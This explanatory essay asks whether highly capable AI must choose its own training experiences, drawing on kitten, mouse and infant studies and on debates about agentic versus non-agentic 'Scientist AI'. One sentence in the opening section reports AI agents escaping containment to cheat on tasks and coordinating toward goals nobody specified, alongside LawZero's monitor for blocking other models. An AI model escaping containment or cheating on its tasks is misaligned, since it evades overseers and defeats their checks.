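# Does Reaching Advanced Capability Require a Learner to Choose Its Own Experiences?

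## What it means for a learner to choose its own experiences

A learner, whether an animal, a child or a computer program, improves by changing in response to data. Sometimes other people gather the data beforehand, as when engineers train a program on a large collection of text. Sometimes the learner helps produce the data, as when a toddler pulls away a cloth to see what is underneath, or a chess program plays a game and adjusts after losing. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) hold that a learner cannot reach very high capability from a fixed stream of data, and that it has to act, explore and choose what it learns from.

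Whether they are right affects which kinds of powerful AI are possible. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals in the world. Bengio and colleagues trace the gravest risks of AI to combining great ability with agency, which here means pursuing a goal over several steps by choosing actions for their expected results. A Scientist AI would be highly capable without being an agent. But if capability depends on self-chosen experience, a system that only predicts or advises may be unattainable, or so much weaker than its rivals that few people would use it.

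Silver and Sutton (2025) made the opposing case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, arguing that imitating humans probably cannot, on its own, produce superhuman ability in many important fields, and that further progress needs data from a system's own interactions with its environment. Each view now has an organisation behind it. David Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing superintelligence through trial-and-error learning and raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero has since produced a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that would watch, judge and block other models, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer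 to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). The need for such a monitor now looks less hypothetical. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated toward goals that nobody specified.

### Learning from a collection and learning by acting

Pretraining is the standard way to build a language model, a program that predicts text. Engineers collect a very large dataset and show it to the model one stretch at a time. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the training procedure compares these probabilities with the word that follows and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to shrink the error. The next stretch is the same whatever the model predicted, so a model in pretraining is a passive learner, meaning that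 its data do not depend on anything it does.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, give the usual formulation. At each time *t* the system receives an observation *o* and takes an action *a* according to its policy, π(*a* | *o*), a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The environment changes in response and returns a reward *r*, a number that records how well things went. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward it can expect:

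J = E_π [ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

The factor γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The small π beside the E means that the average is taken over the situations this particular policy leads to, so changing the policy also changes the data, unlike in pretraining. The reward usually comes from outside the learner. Kahn explains for a general audience that the person training the model sets the reward and the model learns to maximise it, much as an animal learns which actions bring food.

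The two kinds of learning are hard to compare fairly, because a learner that acts usually sees different things from one that doesn't. Experimenters deal with this by using a yoked control, in which one learner acts and a passive partner receives the same data. In a 1963 experiment, for example, one kitten's walking carried a second kitten around a carousel. If the active partner learns more, the content of the data can't be the reason.

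That still leaves at least two explanations. Acting may matter in itself, because it shows the learner how its movements and sensations are related. Or the active partner may benefit from choosing data that fill gaps in its own knowledge, while the yoked partner receives the same data whether or not they fill its gaps. To separate these explanations, an experimenter needs another comparison, with a learner that does not act but receives data fitted to its own gaps by a curator, meaning whoever picks the data in the learner's place (a teacher, an engineer or another model).

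### Five things that "choosing" can mean

The weakest sense of choosing experiences is contingency, which means that what a learner senses depends on what it has just done. For example, when you turn your head to the left, the scene slides to the right. Contingency doesn't require the learner to have a plan or a preference about what to learn.

Own-behaviour data, which specialists call on-policy data, are data that a learner produces by acting on its current policy. They contain the learner's own mistakes and the situations those mistakes lead to. A system can have contingency and still train on other data. In one arrangement that Jiang and colleagues describe, an exploring policy collects all the experience. A separate policy, the one the engineers want, trains on that experience with a statistical correction for the difference between the two policies.

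Selection means choosing which of the available examples to learn from next. A language student who sets aside the flashcards she already knows is selecting, and so is a program that requests labels only for the images it is unsure how to classify. Selection changes how often and in what order a learner sees the examples, but it doesn't add new ones. Jiang and colleagues distinguish it from what they call active collection, the search for informative data that no existing dataset or simulator contains. Their argument is mainly about active collection, which they think the field has neglected.

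An example of theirs shows how far apart own-behaviour data and selection can be. Suppose an AI assistant shops on the web for its user, and early on it finds good deals on Amazon. It visits Amazon more often, so its new training data consist more and more of Amazon's pages. It gets better at using Amazon, earns more reward there, and eventually goes nowhere else, though other shops may be cheaper. All of its data come from its own behaviour, and its learning has stopped. In symbols, write θ for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that a model with those parameters brings in, and L for its error on a piece of data Z. The assistant is stuck at a θ* for which

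θ* = arg min_θ E_{Z ~ D(θ*)} [ L(Z, θ) ]

The model retrains on data it has produced, and the current model already fits those data best. A passive learner can't get stuck this way because its D doesn't depend on θ, though a fixed dataset has its own gaps.

Intervention is setting a variable oneself and observing what follows, as in an experiment. Many actions are not interventions in this sense. A driver who brakes hard only on wet roads cannot tell from her own experience whether the braking or the water makes the car skid. She would have to brake hard on a dry road too. A learner can also intervene without choosing the interventions, as when a pupil flips switches in the order given in a laboratory manual.

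Self-set goals are goals a learner picks for itself to practise or explore, like a child's decision to cross the room on one foot. Ordinary reinforcement learning has none, since the trainer supplies the reward. Even the ambitious agents in Silver and Sutton's essay would mostly not set their own goals. For example, a user might ask for help getting fitter, and the system would turn that request into a reward calculated from heart rate, sleep and steps. Such an agent could act for months, gather its own data and try things out, while still pursuing a goal that someone else chose.

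Four familiar cases show how the senses come apart.

| Learner | Contingency | Own-behaviour data | Selection | Intervention | Self-set goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger looking out of a car window | Slight: eyes and head only | Slight | Only among things in view | No | Possible, such as spotting red cars |
| Student on a fixed syllabus | In marks and corrections, not in topics | Yes: her own exercises | No | Only where the syllabus prescribes it | No |
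| Reader of a whole library in shelf order | Almost none | No | No | No | No |
| Chess program playing itself | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes, within the game | No: the rules define winning |

The library reader is the closest human counterpart to a model in pretraining. She can read faster or slower, but she can't change the words on the page. The phrase "fixed syllabus" only partly describes the student's position, because someone else chooses her exercises but she learns about her own errors each time one is marked.

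The chess program is the most instructive of the four because it shows that data can fit a learner without the learner selecting them. Its opponent improves exactly as fast as it does, so its games stay near the edge of its ability even though nothing in the program needs to pick games for their difficulty. Silver and Sutton list backgammon, Go, chess and poker among the games in which programs that learned through self-play matched or passed human players. Their leading example outside games is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind. It began somewhat like the library reader, with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, and then became more like the chess program, generating a hundred million more proofs by working against a program that checks them.

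These distinctions are all matters of degree, as the passenger's moving eyes suggest. People in the "passive" condition of an experiment are still awake and attend to some things more than others, which psychologists and philosophers of perception have had to take into account. One proposal splits activity into three dimensions: initiation (who starts the action), control (who adjusts it along the way) and monitoring (who keeps track of how it is going). The driver initiates and controls the journey. A passenger may monitor every turn or be half asleep, and an observer would struggle to tell which. An experimenter can fairly easily stop a subject from initiating an action, but has much less control over whether the subject monitors it. "Active" and "passive" are therefore best read as comparisons within a single experiment, and a passive condition in one laboratory may involve more activity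 than one in another.

### Three strengths of "require"

The claim that capability requires chosen experience can have at least three strengths. It may mean that capability is impossible without chosen experience, that it is possible but takes far more data, computation or time, or only that choosing helps.

Research on perceptual learning uses similar terms for the role of self-produced movement. A factor is constitutive if it is an inseparable part of something, enabling if the thing cannot happen without it, and contextual if it affects how the thing turns out but not whether it happens. James Gibson, the founder of ecological psychology, treated voluntary movement as roughly contextual, since it might direct attention but passive movement should be enough. Eleanor Gibson, who studied how perception develops, treated it as enabling. The enactive school, which views perceiving as a kind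 of skilful doing, treats the learner's activity as constitutive of perceptual learning.

The two sets of terms only partly overlap. "Impossible without it" covers both constitutive and enabling factors, which need different evidence. If activity is part of the definition of perceptual learning, no experiment could produce perceptual learning without it. But if activity is only said to enable learning, one clear case of a passive learner succeeding would refute the claim. "Contextual" covers both a factor that saves a learner five minutes and one that saves a thousand years. That difference may not matter to a psychologist who wants to know whether a skill can develop at all, but it matters a lot to which AI systems people will build.

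Writers on AI also differ in how strong a claim they make. Jiang and colleagues make the strongest kind, that increasingly general intelligence arises "if and only if" open-ended exploration keeps broadening what a system can do. They count one model as more general than another, relative to a set of tasks, if it performs acceptably on more of them and at least matches the other wherever the other performs acceptably. An *increasingly* general intelligence keeps improving by that measure. Their necessity claim is therefore about endless improvement, and is compatible with a passive learner reaching some very high level and stopping there. Silver and Sutton are more guarded about necessity, writing that imitation "likely cannot" suffice, but they set a more definite target, performance beyond that of humans.

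### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument that competition will push AI toward agency can be set out as follows.

- P1: Advanced capability needs data fitted to what the learner does not yet know or do well.
- P2: Only the learner can supply that fit well enough.
- P3: A system that picks its own data is an agent or becomes one.
- P4: Capability pressure, the incentive developers have to adopt whatever makes their systems more capable, makes them adopt such systems whatever they intend.

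P1 is about the data and doesn't specify who picks them. Jiang and colleagues give three conditions for a good fit when a teacher program designs practice tasks for a student program. The student must not already succeed fully at the task, it must be able to improve at it efficiently, and the solution must not conflict with what other tasks require. The first two conditions rule out tasks from which the student would learn nothing more because it has already solved them, or very little because they are hopelessly hard.

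P2 rules out the curator. Jiang and colleagues leave this point open, since they ask what data "the system designer (or the system itself)" should collect next. In their example, engineers notice that an assistant is weak on song lyrics and send a web crawler to fetch some. The engineers are acting as curators, and Jiang and colleagues add that such work is costly and prone to human bias. Silver and Sutton come closer to asserting P2. They argue that a strong learner will soon outgrow any static procedure for generating data, so the source of data has to improve along with the learner. Richard Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the two call synthetic (artificially generated) training data "a big mistake".

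P3 is the first premise that Bengio and colleagues reject. They hold that a system can form hypotheses and design good experiments to test them without human-like agency, because it can base the designs on its probabilistic predictions. For instance, such a system might work out which measurement would best distinguish between two theories and leave people to decide whether to take it. They also propose a fixed training objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world, to make unplanned agency less likely.

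P4 concerns developers more than learners. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues for it on the ground that agents will outperform purely advisory systems at learning as well as at acting. How much the argument depends on P4 is determined by how strong "require" is in P1 and P2. If passive learners cannot reach advanced capability, then given P3 every advanced system is an agent, and competition affects only how soon one appears. If passive learners can get there with more resources, a developer could choose to use them, and the outcome depends on how much more is needed and whether competition from rivals would allow that choice.

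The argument also requires "picks its own data" to mean the same thing throughout. If P2 held only for data from the learner's own behaviour, and P3 were plausible only for systems that set their own goals, both premises would be true in some sense but the conclusion wouldn't follow. The two meanings differ, since the chess program trains entirely on its own games but has never set a goal.

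## Kittens, mice and children whose movement was restricted

The best-known evidence that a learner must produce its own experience comes from an experiment on kittens, which Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963 as *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*. They tested whether an animal can learn to steer by sight if its own walking doesn't cause the changes in what it sees.

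### The carousel

Held and Hein used ten pairs of kittens. Each pair spent three hours a day in a carousel, a bar that turned on a central post inside a small drum with striped walls. The active kitten could walk in a harness at one end of the bar, while its partner sat in a gondola at the other. A linkage transferred the active kitten's movements to the gondola, so the stripes moved past both kittens in much the same way. Between sessions the kittens lived in darkness.

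The experimenters gave the kittens three tests. They lowered a kitten toward a table edge to see whether it stretched out its forepaws, and moved an object quickly toward its face to see whether it blinked. They also put it on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath one half and far below the other. A kitten that can judge depth steps down from the central bridge onto the side that looks shallow.

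Every active kitten went to the shallow side in all 12 of its descents. The passive kittens went there in 64 of their 120 descents, about what chance would give (60, give or take five or six). More time in the gondola didn't seem to help, since two of the passive kittens had 126 hours of exposure, while the active kittens had between 9 and 63. Eight of the passive kittens were then free to walk about in a lit room, and after 48 hours they behaved normally. Their eyes had evidently been sound all along, and they could learn what they had missed within two days.

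The carousel experiment tests contingency, which is one of the things "choosing one's experiences" can mean. The scene moved when the active kitten stepped forward, but the passive kitten's leg movements had no effect on what it saw. The experiment hardly tests selection, because the active kitten could decide when and how fast to walk but saw the same stripes whatever it did. The result therefore gives no support to the idea that learners do better by picking material that fills the gaps in their knowledge. The passive kitten still had some contingency, since it could turn its head and move its eyes, but it lacked a reliable link between walking and seeing.

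The passive kitten may also not be a neutral baseline, because riding might do harm. A kitten whose leg movements don't change what it sees could be learning that the two are unrelated. Hein, Held and Gower investigated this in *Development and Segmentation of Visually Controlled Movement by Selective Exposure During Rearing* (1970). They let some kittens ride passively, then gave them the active role for a few hours a day. These kittens needed significantly more hours to begin stretching out their paws toward an approaching surface than kittens that had walked from the start. So part of the original gap between partners probably reflects what riding taught the passive kitten. Compared with a kitten that had seen nothing, the advantage of walking may be smaller than the gap measured in the carousel.

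In another of their experiments, one kitten was both the active and the passive subject. It walked with one eye open, and at other times the experimenters transported it with only the other eye open. It passed the paw test and the visual cliff when using the eye that had been open during walking, but failed both with the other eye. Because both eyes belonged to the same animal, this rules out the possibility that passive kittens are just too timid or sluggish to respond to what they see.

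In the remaining experiment, kittens that had seen their forelimbs through only one eye could later guide a reach with that eye but not with the other. Hein and Held had already found in 1967 that kittens prevented from seeing their paws could still use sight to guide their walking. Kittens seem to learn these skills separately, each depending on whether the kitten has seen the effects of that particular movement.

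### Prisms and wheelchairs

Held had been making similar comparisons on human adults since the 1950s. A prism in front of the eyes shifts the scene to one side, so a person who reaches for a cup misses it. With practice the person's aim improves, and when the prism comes off they miss in the opposite direction for a while. In a 1958 study by Held and Hein, people looked through a prism at their own hand while they moved it, while an experimenter moved it for them, or while it lay still. Only the people who moved the hand themselves learned to compensate. Held and Bossom (1961) found that people wearing prisms adapted if they walked around, but not if an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair.

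Held and Mikaelian (1964) tested whether the people in the wheelchair had failed to adapt only because someone else was in charge. When people drove the wheelchair themselves, they still didn't adapt, which is hard to reconcile with the view that being in control is what helps. Held and Mikaelian concluded that the feedback has to come from the same behaviour that needs correcting. The test measured the sense of direction that people use in walking, and turning the wheels by hand taught them little about that. The drivers might have adapted eventually, since they were also having to learn how to drive a wheelchair.

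Other laboratories had trouble reproducing Held's results. Weinstein, Sersen and Weinstein (1964), Pick and Hay (1965), Singer and Day (1966) and several later teams found no significant difference between active and passive movement. Howard, Craske and Templeton (1965) even obtained adaptation with no movement. A likely explanation is that someone wearing prisms sees the hand in one place and feels it in another, whoever moves the arm, and registering this discrepancy gives them enough information to correct their aim. Even in Held's experiments, a few passive participants adapted partly or fully. By the time Robert Welch reviewed the field in *Perceptual Modification* (1978), most researchers had concluded that self-produced movement makes adaptation easier but isn't essential.

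This conclusion may not apply to the kittens, because a kitten reared in the dark has to learn from nothing how sight and movement fit together. An adult already has a working sense of this and only has to shift it by a few degrees, so the size of the error alone could be enough information.

### Was it attention?

The kitten study was also hard to replicate, and Walk, Shepherd and Miller, in *Attention and the Depth Perception of Kittens* (1988), suspected that the passive kittens had paid less attention. A kitten riding past stripes for three hours has little reason to look at them. They gave some passive kittens toy cars to watch as they raced round a track, and put others in a go-cart that moved when the kittens lifted their heads and closed a switch. None of these kittens could walk, yet the ones that took an interest in their surroundings could tell the deep side of the cliff from the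 shallow side. Kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention could not.

Walking is therefore not necessary for judging depth, but the study doesn't show that attention alone is sufficient. The go-cart kittens controlled their own motion, if only by lifting their heads. The kittens watching the cars moved their heads freely and often, and each movement gave them a cue to depth by making near things shift more than far things. Attention and movement would also have supported each other, since a kitten unable to follow the cars would probably have lost interest in them.

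Some kittens had the opposite combination, with plenty to look at and freedom to walk but no eye movements. In *Animal Preparations to Assess Neurophysiological Effects of Bio-Dynamic Environments*, a progress report to the US Navy's research office, Hein (1980) described cutting the nerves to the muscles of one eye in dark-reared kittens and stitching the other eye shut. The kittens then lived in an ordinary lit laboratory. For 12 weeks, five of them kept colliding with obstacles and failing to step across a gap onto a platform off to one side. In the thirteenth week the nerves began to grow back and the eyes started to move. A week later the kittens ran the obstacle course without a collision. A different operation permanently paralysed the eye in four other kittens, which still could not guide their movements by sight a year later.

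Paralysing the eye also blurs nearby objects, so Hein tested whether blur alone could explain the result. He gave four other kittens eye drops that blurred their vision but left their eyes free to move, and they were steering normally within a week. Animals that had learned to steer by sight before the operation could still do it afterwards, so eye movements seem to matter for learning the skill but not for using it. Hein proposed that a kitten first learns how each eye movement shifts the image, which gives it a map of visual space around the eye, and that head movements, then walking and finally reaching extend this map.

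Boredom is unlikely to explain these failures. Attention could still matter, though, because an animal with a paralysed eye can't glance at whatever interests it. The one-eye carousel experiment has a similar weakness, because the kitten may have lost interest every time it rode. Inattention explains the reaching result less well, since there the kitten lacked the sight of its own limbs. The most plausible reading is that an interested animal can learn to tell near from far without walking, provided its head and eyes can move. Learning to steer a limb by sight seems to require seeing that limb move.

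### What was missing in the brain

In 2017, Alexander Attinger, Bo Wang and Georg Keller published a version of the carousel experiment that used mice in virtual reality. *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex* (Attinger, 2018) gives the details. The mice lived in darkness from birth, apart from six two-hour sessions that began when they were 32 days old. In each session a mouse ran on top of a ball, with its head held still, between the striped walls of a virtual corridor. In each pair, the coupled mouse's running moved the corridor. The uncoupled mouse saw the same images in a separate apparatus and could run freely, but its running didn't affect what it saw. Both groups ran about the same amount, so exercise can't account for any difference between them.

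Attinger and his colleagues then recorded the activity of 2,259 excitatory neurons in nine coupled mice and 2,104 in nine uncoupled ones. The neurons were in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. While a mouse was running, they sometimes froze the corridor for one second, which they called a mismatch. Later they replayed the same images, including the freezes, regardless of what the mouse was doing, and examined the neurons' activity when it was standing still.

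In the coupled mice 38% of the neurons responded to a mismatch, compared with 20% in the uncoupled mice. When the same freeze was replayed to coupled mice that weren't running, it produced no average response, so the neurons had been responding to a conflict between running and seeing. In uncoupled mice the replayed freeze produced as large a response as the mismatch, which suggests that their neurons were mostly responding to the picture stopping. Both groups responded normally when the mouse started to run and when the picture started to move, so the uncoupled mice had the signals for movement and for vision, but they had not learned to compare them.

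Attinger proposed a simple model of the comparison. Write *R* for running speed and *V* for the speed at which the scene moves past. The input to a mismatch neuron is then roughly

αR + βV, with α > 0 and β < 0

Running excites the neuron and the moving scene inhibits it. While the two match, they roughly cancel. When the corridor freezes, *V* drops to zero, the inhibition stops and the neuron fires. In coupled mice, neurons that were more active during running tended to be less active when the scene moved, whereas in uncoupled mice running and visual motion tended to push a neuron's activity in the same direction. The model is crude, explaining on average about 6% of the variation in a neuron's activity, compared with 2% for a model using vision alone and 3% for one using running alone. But directly manipulating the circuit produced evidence that supports it. The inhibition seems to come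 from cells called somatostatin interneurons, and when the experimenters switched these cells on during a mismatch, the response disappeared.

As with the kittens, ordinary experience repaired the deficit quickly. The uncoupled mice were moved into normal day-and-night lighting and had some sessions in which their running controlled the corridor. Over eight days, their mismatch responses and those of the coupled mice became equal, partly because the coupled mice's responses shrank. Attinger suggests that training with little besides forward running had caused their visual cortex to overrepresent that movement. In a separate group, both coupled and uncoupled mice learned to navigate a virtual environment within six one-hour sessions.

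These findings don't show where the learning takes place, since the visual cortex might only reflect changes elsewhere in the brain. To test this, Widmer and colleagues (2022), in *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, removed NMDA receptors, molecules that neurons use to strengthen their connections, from the visual cortex of young mice that had never seen light. They then gave the mice the usual coupled sessions. Although the mice's movements controlled what they saw, their mismatch responses were about as weak as those of mice reared without coupling. Removing the receptors from adults that had grown up in normal light didn't change their mismatch responses.

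The early loss also affected behaviour. Widmer and colleagues trained mice for an hour a day to steer down a virtual corridor for water. After seven days, six mice that had lost the receptors before they first saw the world had not improved, but thirteen mice that had lost them as adults and six dark-reared mice with intact receptors had. The experimenters also turned the scene suddenly by 30 degrees, and only the two comparison groups learned to turn back. The adult group learned despite lacking the receptors throughout training, so the young group's trouble must go back to its first experience. Attinger's uncoupled mice suffered little lasting harm from missing the right experience, whereas mice that had the experience when their visual cortex couldn't learn from it still struggled later.

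Related work suggests that attention and self-movement may not be such separate explanations. Jordan and Keller (2023), in *The locus coeruleus broadcasts prediction errors across the cortex*, recorded from nerve fibres of the locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells that supplies the cortex with noradrenaline and responds to novel and unexpected events. The fibres became active when the corridor froze while a mouse was running, and more so the faster it ran. They also became active when the scene began to move while the mouse stood still. In both cases, the size of the error, |R − V|, jumped. Stimulating the fibres for minutes produced changes in the visual cortex that normally take days of experience.

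If kittens work the same way, walking would regularly trigger a signal that speeds up learning, because a young animal's predictions about its own movement are often wrong. Toy cars might also trigger it, but stripes drifting past a gondola would probably stop being surprising within minutes. This is speculation, but it would explain why interesting surroundings can make up for some of what a passive animal lacks.

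### What crawling and walking change

Putting babies in the carousel would be unethical, so researchers compare infants who have begun to crawl with infants of the same age who haven't. Joseph Campos, who argued in his review *Travel Broadens the Mind* (2000) that locomotion is a turning point in development, had earlier studied fear of heights this way. When his team lowered infants toward the deep side of a visual cliff, heart rates rose, a sign of wariness, only in those who had experience moving around.

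The way infants search for hidden objects also changes. If an experimenter hides a toy several times in one place and then, in full view, hides it in another, young infants keep looking in the old place. Most stop making this mistake at around 12 months. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reviews the evidence that locomotion is involved. At eight and a half months, infants who could crawl or had used a baby-walker did better than infants of that age who had never moved around by themselves. At seven and a half months, infants with less than four weeks of experience did no better than those with none, which suggests that the amount of practice matters. At nine months, crawlers looked longer at the mirror image of an object they had seen before than at the object itself, as if they could rotate it in their minds and notice the difference,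 while non-crawlers looked equally long at both.

Comparisons like these can mislead, because a baby who crawls early may have a brain that is ahead in other ways. The baby-walker studies address this problem best, since walkers let infants move around before they can crawl. They don't fully solve it, because parents decide who gets a walker. Longer studies have mixed results. In one that Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière describe, children who walked earlier used more words for place and direction at 32 months. In another, the age at which children reached their motor milestones did not predict their spatial memory at four or six, but the amount they explored did. Exploring included playing with blocks and nesting cups as well as moving around. Walking may therefore matter mainly because it gives a child more to explore, in which case children who start late can catch up.

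Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, has found that infants learn narrow lessons from moving. In *Cliff or Step?* (2013), she and Kari Kretch put infants at the edge of a real drop whose height they could adjust, with an experimenter ready to catch anyone who fell. Experienced crawlers aged 12 months refused to go over the high drops, but infants of the same age who had just learned to walk repeatedly stepped over the edge. Experienced walkers aged 18 months held back. If crawling had taught the infants that heights are dangerous, the new walkers should have avoided the drops too. Kretch and Adolph concluded that infants learn what their bodies can do in a given posture and have to learn it again when the posture changes. The kittens that could use sight to guide their walking but not their reaching show much the same pattern.

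In *Variations in Infants' Physical and Social Environments Shape Spontaneous Locomotion*, Hoch, Hospodar and colleagues from Adolph's group make the more general claim that infants have to generate their own input to acquire motor skills, unlike cognitive, linguistic and social skills. A baby can learn words from other people's speech, but watching them walk doesn't teach her how far she can lean before she falls. This argument rests on the nature of the skills, and a study of infants at play can't test it. A better test would be to find children who have moved very little and see what they know.

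### Children who never walked

Some children with spinal muscular atrophy come close to fitting this description. In this inherited disease, which affects about one newborn in 6,000, the spinal cord nerve cells that drive the muscles degenerate. Children with type 2, the intermediate form, usually learn to sit but never crawl or walk. James Rivière's laboratory in France ran three studies comparing healthy toddlers with toddlers of the same age who had type 2 and had never driven a motorised wheelchair. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière report the results.

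| Children with type 2 | Task | Result against healthy children |
|---|---|---|
| 12, aged 21 to 36 months | Find an object under one of several cups after the tray has turned half a circle | No difference |
| 14, aged 20 to 36 months | Track an object moved out of sight among three hiding places | Significantly better |
| 12, aged 24 to 37 months | Understand and use French words for spatial relations | Equal in understanding, better in use |

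In the language study, the children with the disease were especially far ahead on "in front of" and "behind", which are among the hardest prepositions for young children. The samples are small, and the better-than-normal results need replication. But if spatial thinking required moving around, these children should have done clearly worse than normal, and they didn't.

Zappa and colleagues (2021) studied children with even less movement. Their 22 participants had type 1, a more severe form in which untreated children never learn to sit unaided. The children's reasoning and language comprehension were generally in the normal range, though many could hardly speak. These results extend the evidence from spatial tasks to more general abilities.

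Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière consider two explanations for the toddlers' success. One is that the children get other people to act for them. A child who can't fetch a cup can ask for it, and has a strong incentive to learn the words to specify exactly which cup and where it is. The other is that the children pay closer attention. In the task with three hiding places, the children with the disease took longer than the others to start reaching on the first trial but not on the second. Weak muscles would have slowed them both times, so they may have been thinking harder on the first trial.

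These children are active learners under either explanation. They look where they like, turn their heads, handle things within reach and ask for what they want, and the people around them respond. Unlike the carousel kitten, which was carried around the drum with no control over its movement, they have a good deal of influence over what happens in front of them, even though they stay where they are. They show that a child can do without locomotion, but not that a child can do without choosing. Studies of children's curiosity are more relevant to whether choosing is necessary.

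Drugs and gene therapy introduced since 2016 have let many children with severe forms of the disease survive, and some of them sit or even walk. Clinicians have recently reported delays in thinking and language in some of these children, but the early loss of movement may not be the cause. The disease results from a shortage of a protein that cells throughout the body need, including those in the brain, so it may affect the brain directly. Treatment also changes which children can be tested, since many of the most severely affected would once have died before anyone could assess them. And if immobility caused the delays, treated children should have fewer cognitive problems than untreated children with the same form of the disease, because they generally move more.

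This makes the disease an imperfect test, whether children score low or normally. A low score may come from the disease in the brain, from long illness or time in hospital, or from too little movement, and nobody yet knows how much each contributes. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière point out that brains that develop under unusual conditions may reach the same ability by another route, so a normal score doesn't prove that movement plays no part when a healthy child learns the same thing. Normal scores still count heavily against the claim that moving around is necessary. The reports on treated children would weaken this conclusion only if the children who scored well were also impaired in ways the tests had missed.

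### What this means for P2

For sensorimotor skill, the animal evidence supports something close to P2, the premise that only the learner can supply data that fit it well enough. The passive kitten and the uncoupled mouse saw what their partners saw, but the images matched their partners' movements instead of their own. A curator could not have solved this by choosing different images, because the missing information was how the animal's own muscle commands change what it sees. That information has to come from the animal's own body, and a change as small as going from crawling to walking can make much of it outdated.

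This evidence is too narrow to establish the argument about AI, though. The animals needed what they saw to depend on their own movements, but they needed little or no choice over what they experienced. The coupled mice developed normal comparisons between running and seeing in a corridor where they could choose only when and how fast to run. An engineer could meet the same requirement by having a robot carry out a fixed list of movements and record what its cameras see, so that it produces its own data without choosing any of it.

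It is also unclear whether the learner has to be the one acting. An animal in a gondola can't receive its partner's muscle commands along with its partner's view, but a computer program can receive both, as in a later "tandem" experiment on artificial learners modelled on the carousel. We therefore can't tell from the kitten results whether a program could learn to act from a complete record of another program's actions and observations.

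For general cognition, the evidence is against the strongest form of P2, at least if it means that learners must get their data by moving around. Children who have never crossed a room on their own can know what "behind" means and keep track of hidden objects. Other people supply much of the data they learn from, partly in response to their requests. Every child in these studies could look, ask and get an answer, so the studies don't show how far children could get if nobody responded.

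## How curiosity selects what to learn

The children with spinal muscular atrophy could still choose where to look and what to ask about. Any child has to make such choices, because a room contains far more than she has time to examine. Most of it would teach her nothing, because she either knows it already or can't yet make sense of it. Curiosity is mainly a form of selection, though a child who pokes something to see what happens is also intervening. It's an obvious candidate for the process that matches a learner's data to the gaps in its knowledge. P2 depends on whether a curator could do this equally well.

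### Three rules a curious learner might follow

Suppose a learner can choose among several activities, and write *eᵢ(t)* for its error rate on activity *i* at time *t*. The simplest rule is to seek prediction error, which means going wherever the errors are largest:

choose the *i* with the largest eᵢ(t)

A learner following this rule soon leaves anything it has mastered.

A more sophisticated learner seeks expected information gain. It holds several hypotheses *h* about how something works and gives each a probability. Its uncertainty is the entropy *H* of those probabilities, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011), in *Where science starts*, treat this rule as the standard for choosing an experiment. The value of an action *a* is the amount by which it should reduce the uncertainty, averaged over the results *d* it might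 have:

EIG(a) = Σ_d P(d | a) [ H(h) − H(h | d, a) ]

An action scores well only if different hypotheses predict different results. Once a learner is sure that a coin is fair, for example, tossing it again scores zero because no result would change the learner's mind. But the learner needs a list of the possible hypotheses and the results each predicts, which people and machines rarely have outside simple problems.

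The third rule is to seek learning progress, the rate at which errors are falling. Over a period τ,

LPᵢ(t) = eᵢ(t − τ) − eᵢ(t)

This requires only a record of past errors. We can see how it differs from seeking error by imagining someone who spends a week on three activities and then decides which to continue.

| Activity | Error at start of week | Error at end of week | Score for error-seeker | Score for progress-seeker |
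|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sums (mastered) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Telling two birds apart by their song (learnable) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Calling coin tosses (pure noise) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The error-seeker keeps choosing the coin because its error there never falls. The progress-seeker chooses the birds, but will lose interest in them too when it stops improving.

Learning progress measures only past improvement, so it can't distinguish a subject in which improvement takes a month to appear from one that contains nothing to learn. A beginner at a hard language might also go from 0.50 to 0.50 in the first week.

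### What holds a baby's attention

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) measured which events make infants lose interest. They showed 42 infants, aged seven and eight months, animations of a box that kept opening to reveal either a toy or nothing. The toy's chance of appearing differed between animations, and each animation ran until the infant looked away for a second.

The researchers measured how surprising each event was with a simple statistical model that starts by treating a toy and an empty box as equally likely, then updates its probabilities by counting what happens. If the toy has appeared in *n* of *N* openings, the model gives it a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 2) next time. The surprise of an event with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits. After four toys in a row, a fifth has a probability of 5/6 and a surprise of 0.26 bits, while an empty box would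 have a surprise of 2.6 bits.

Infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising. They were least likely to look away when an event had about a 42% chance of happening (1.25 bits). The effect was small in this experiment and larger in a second one, in which 30 infants watched three boxes.

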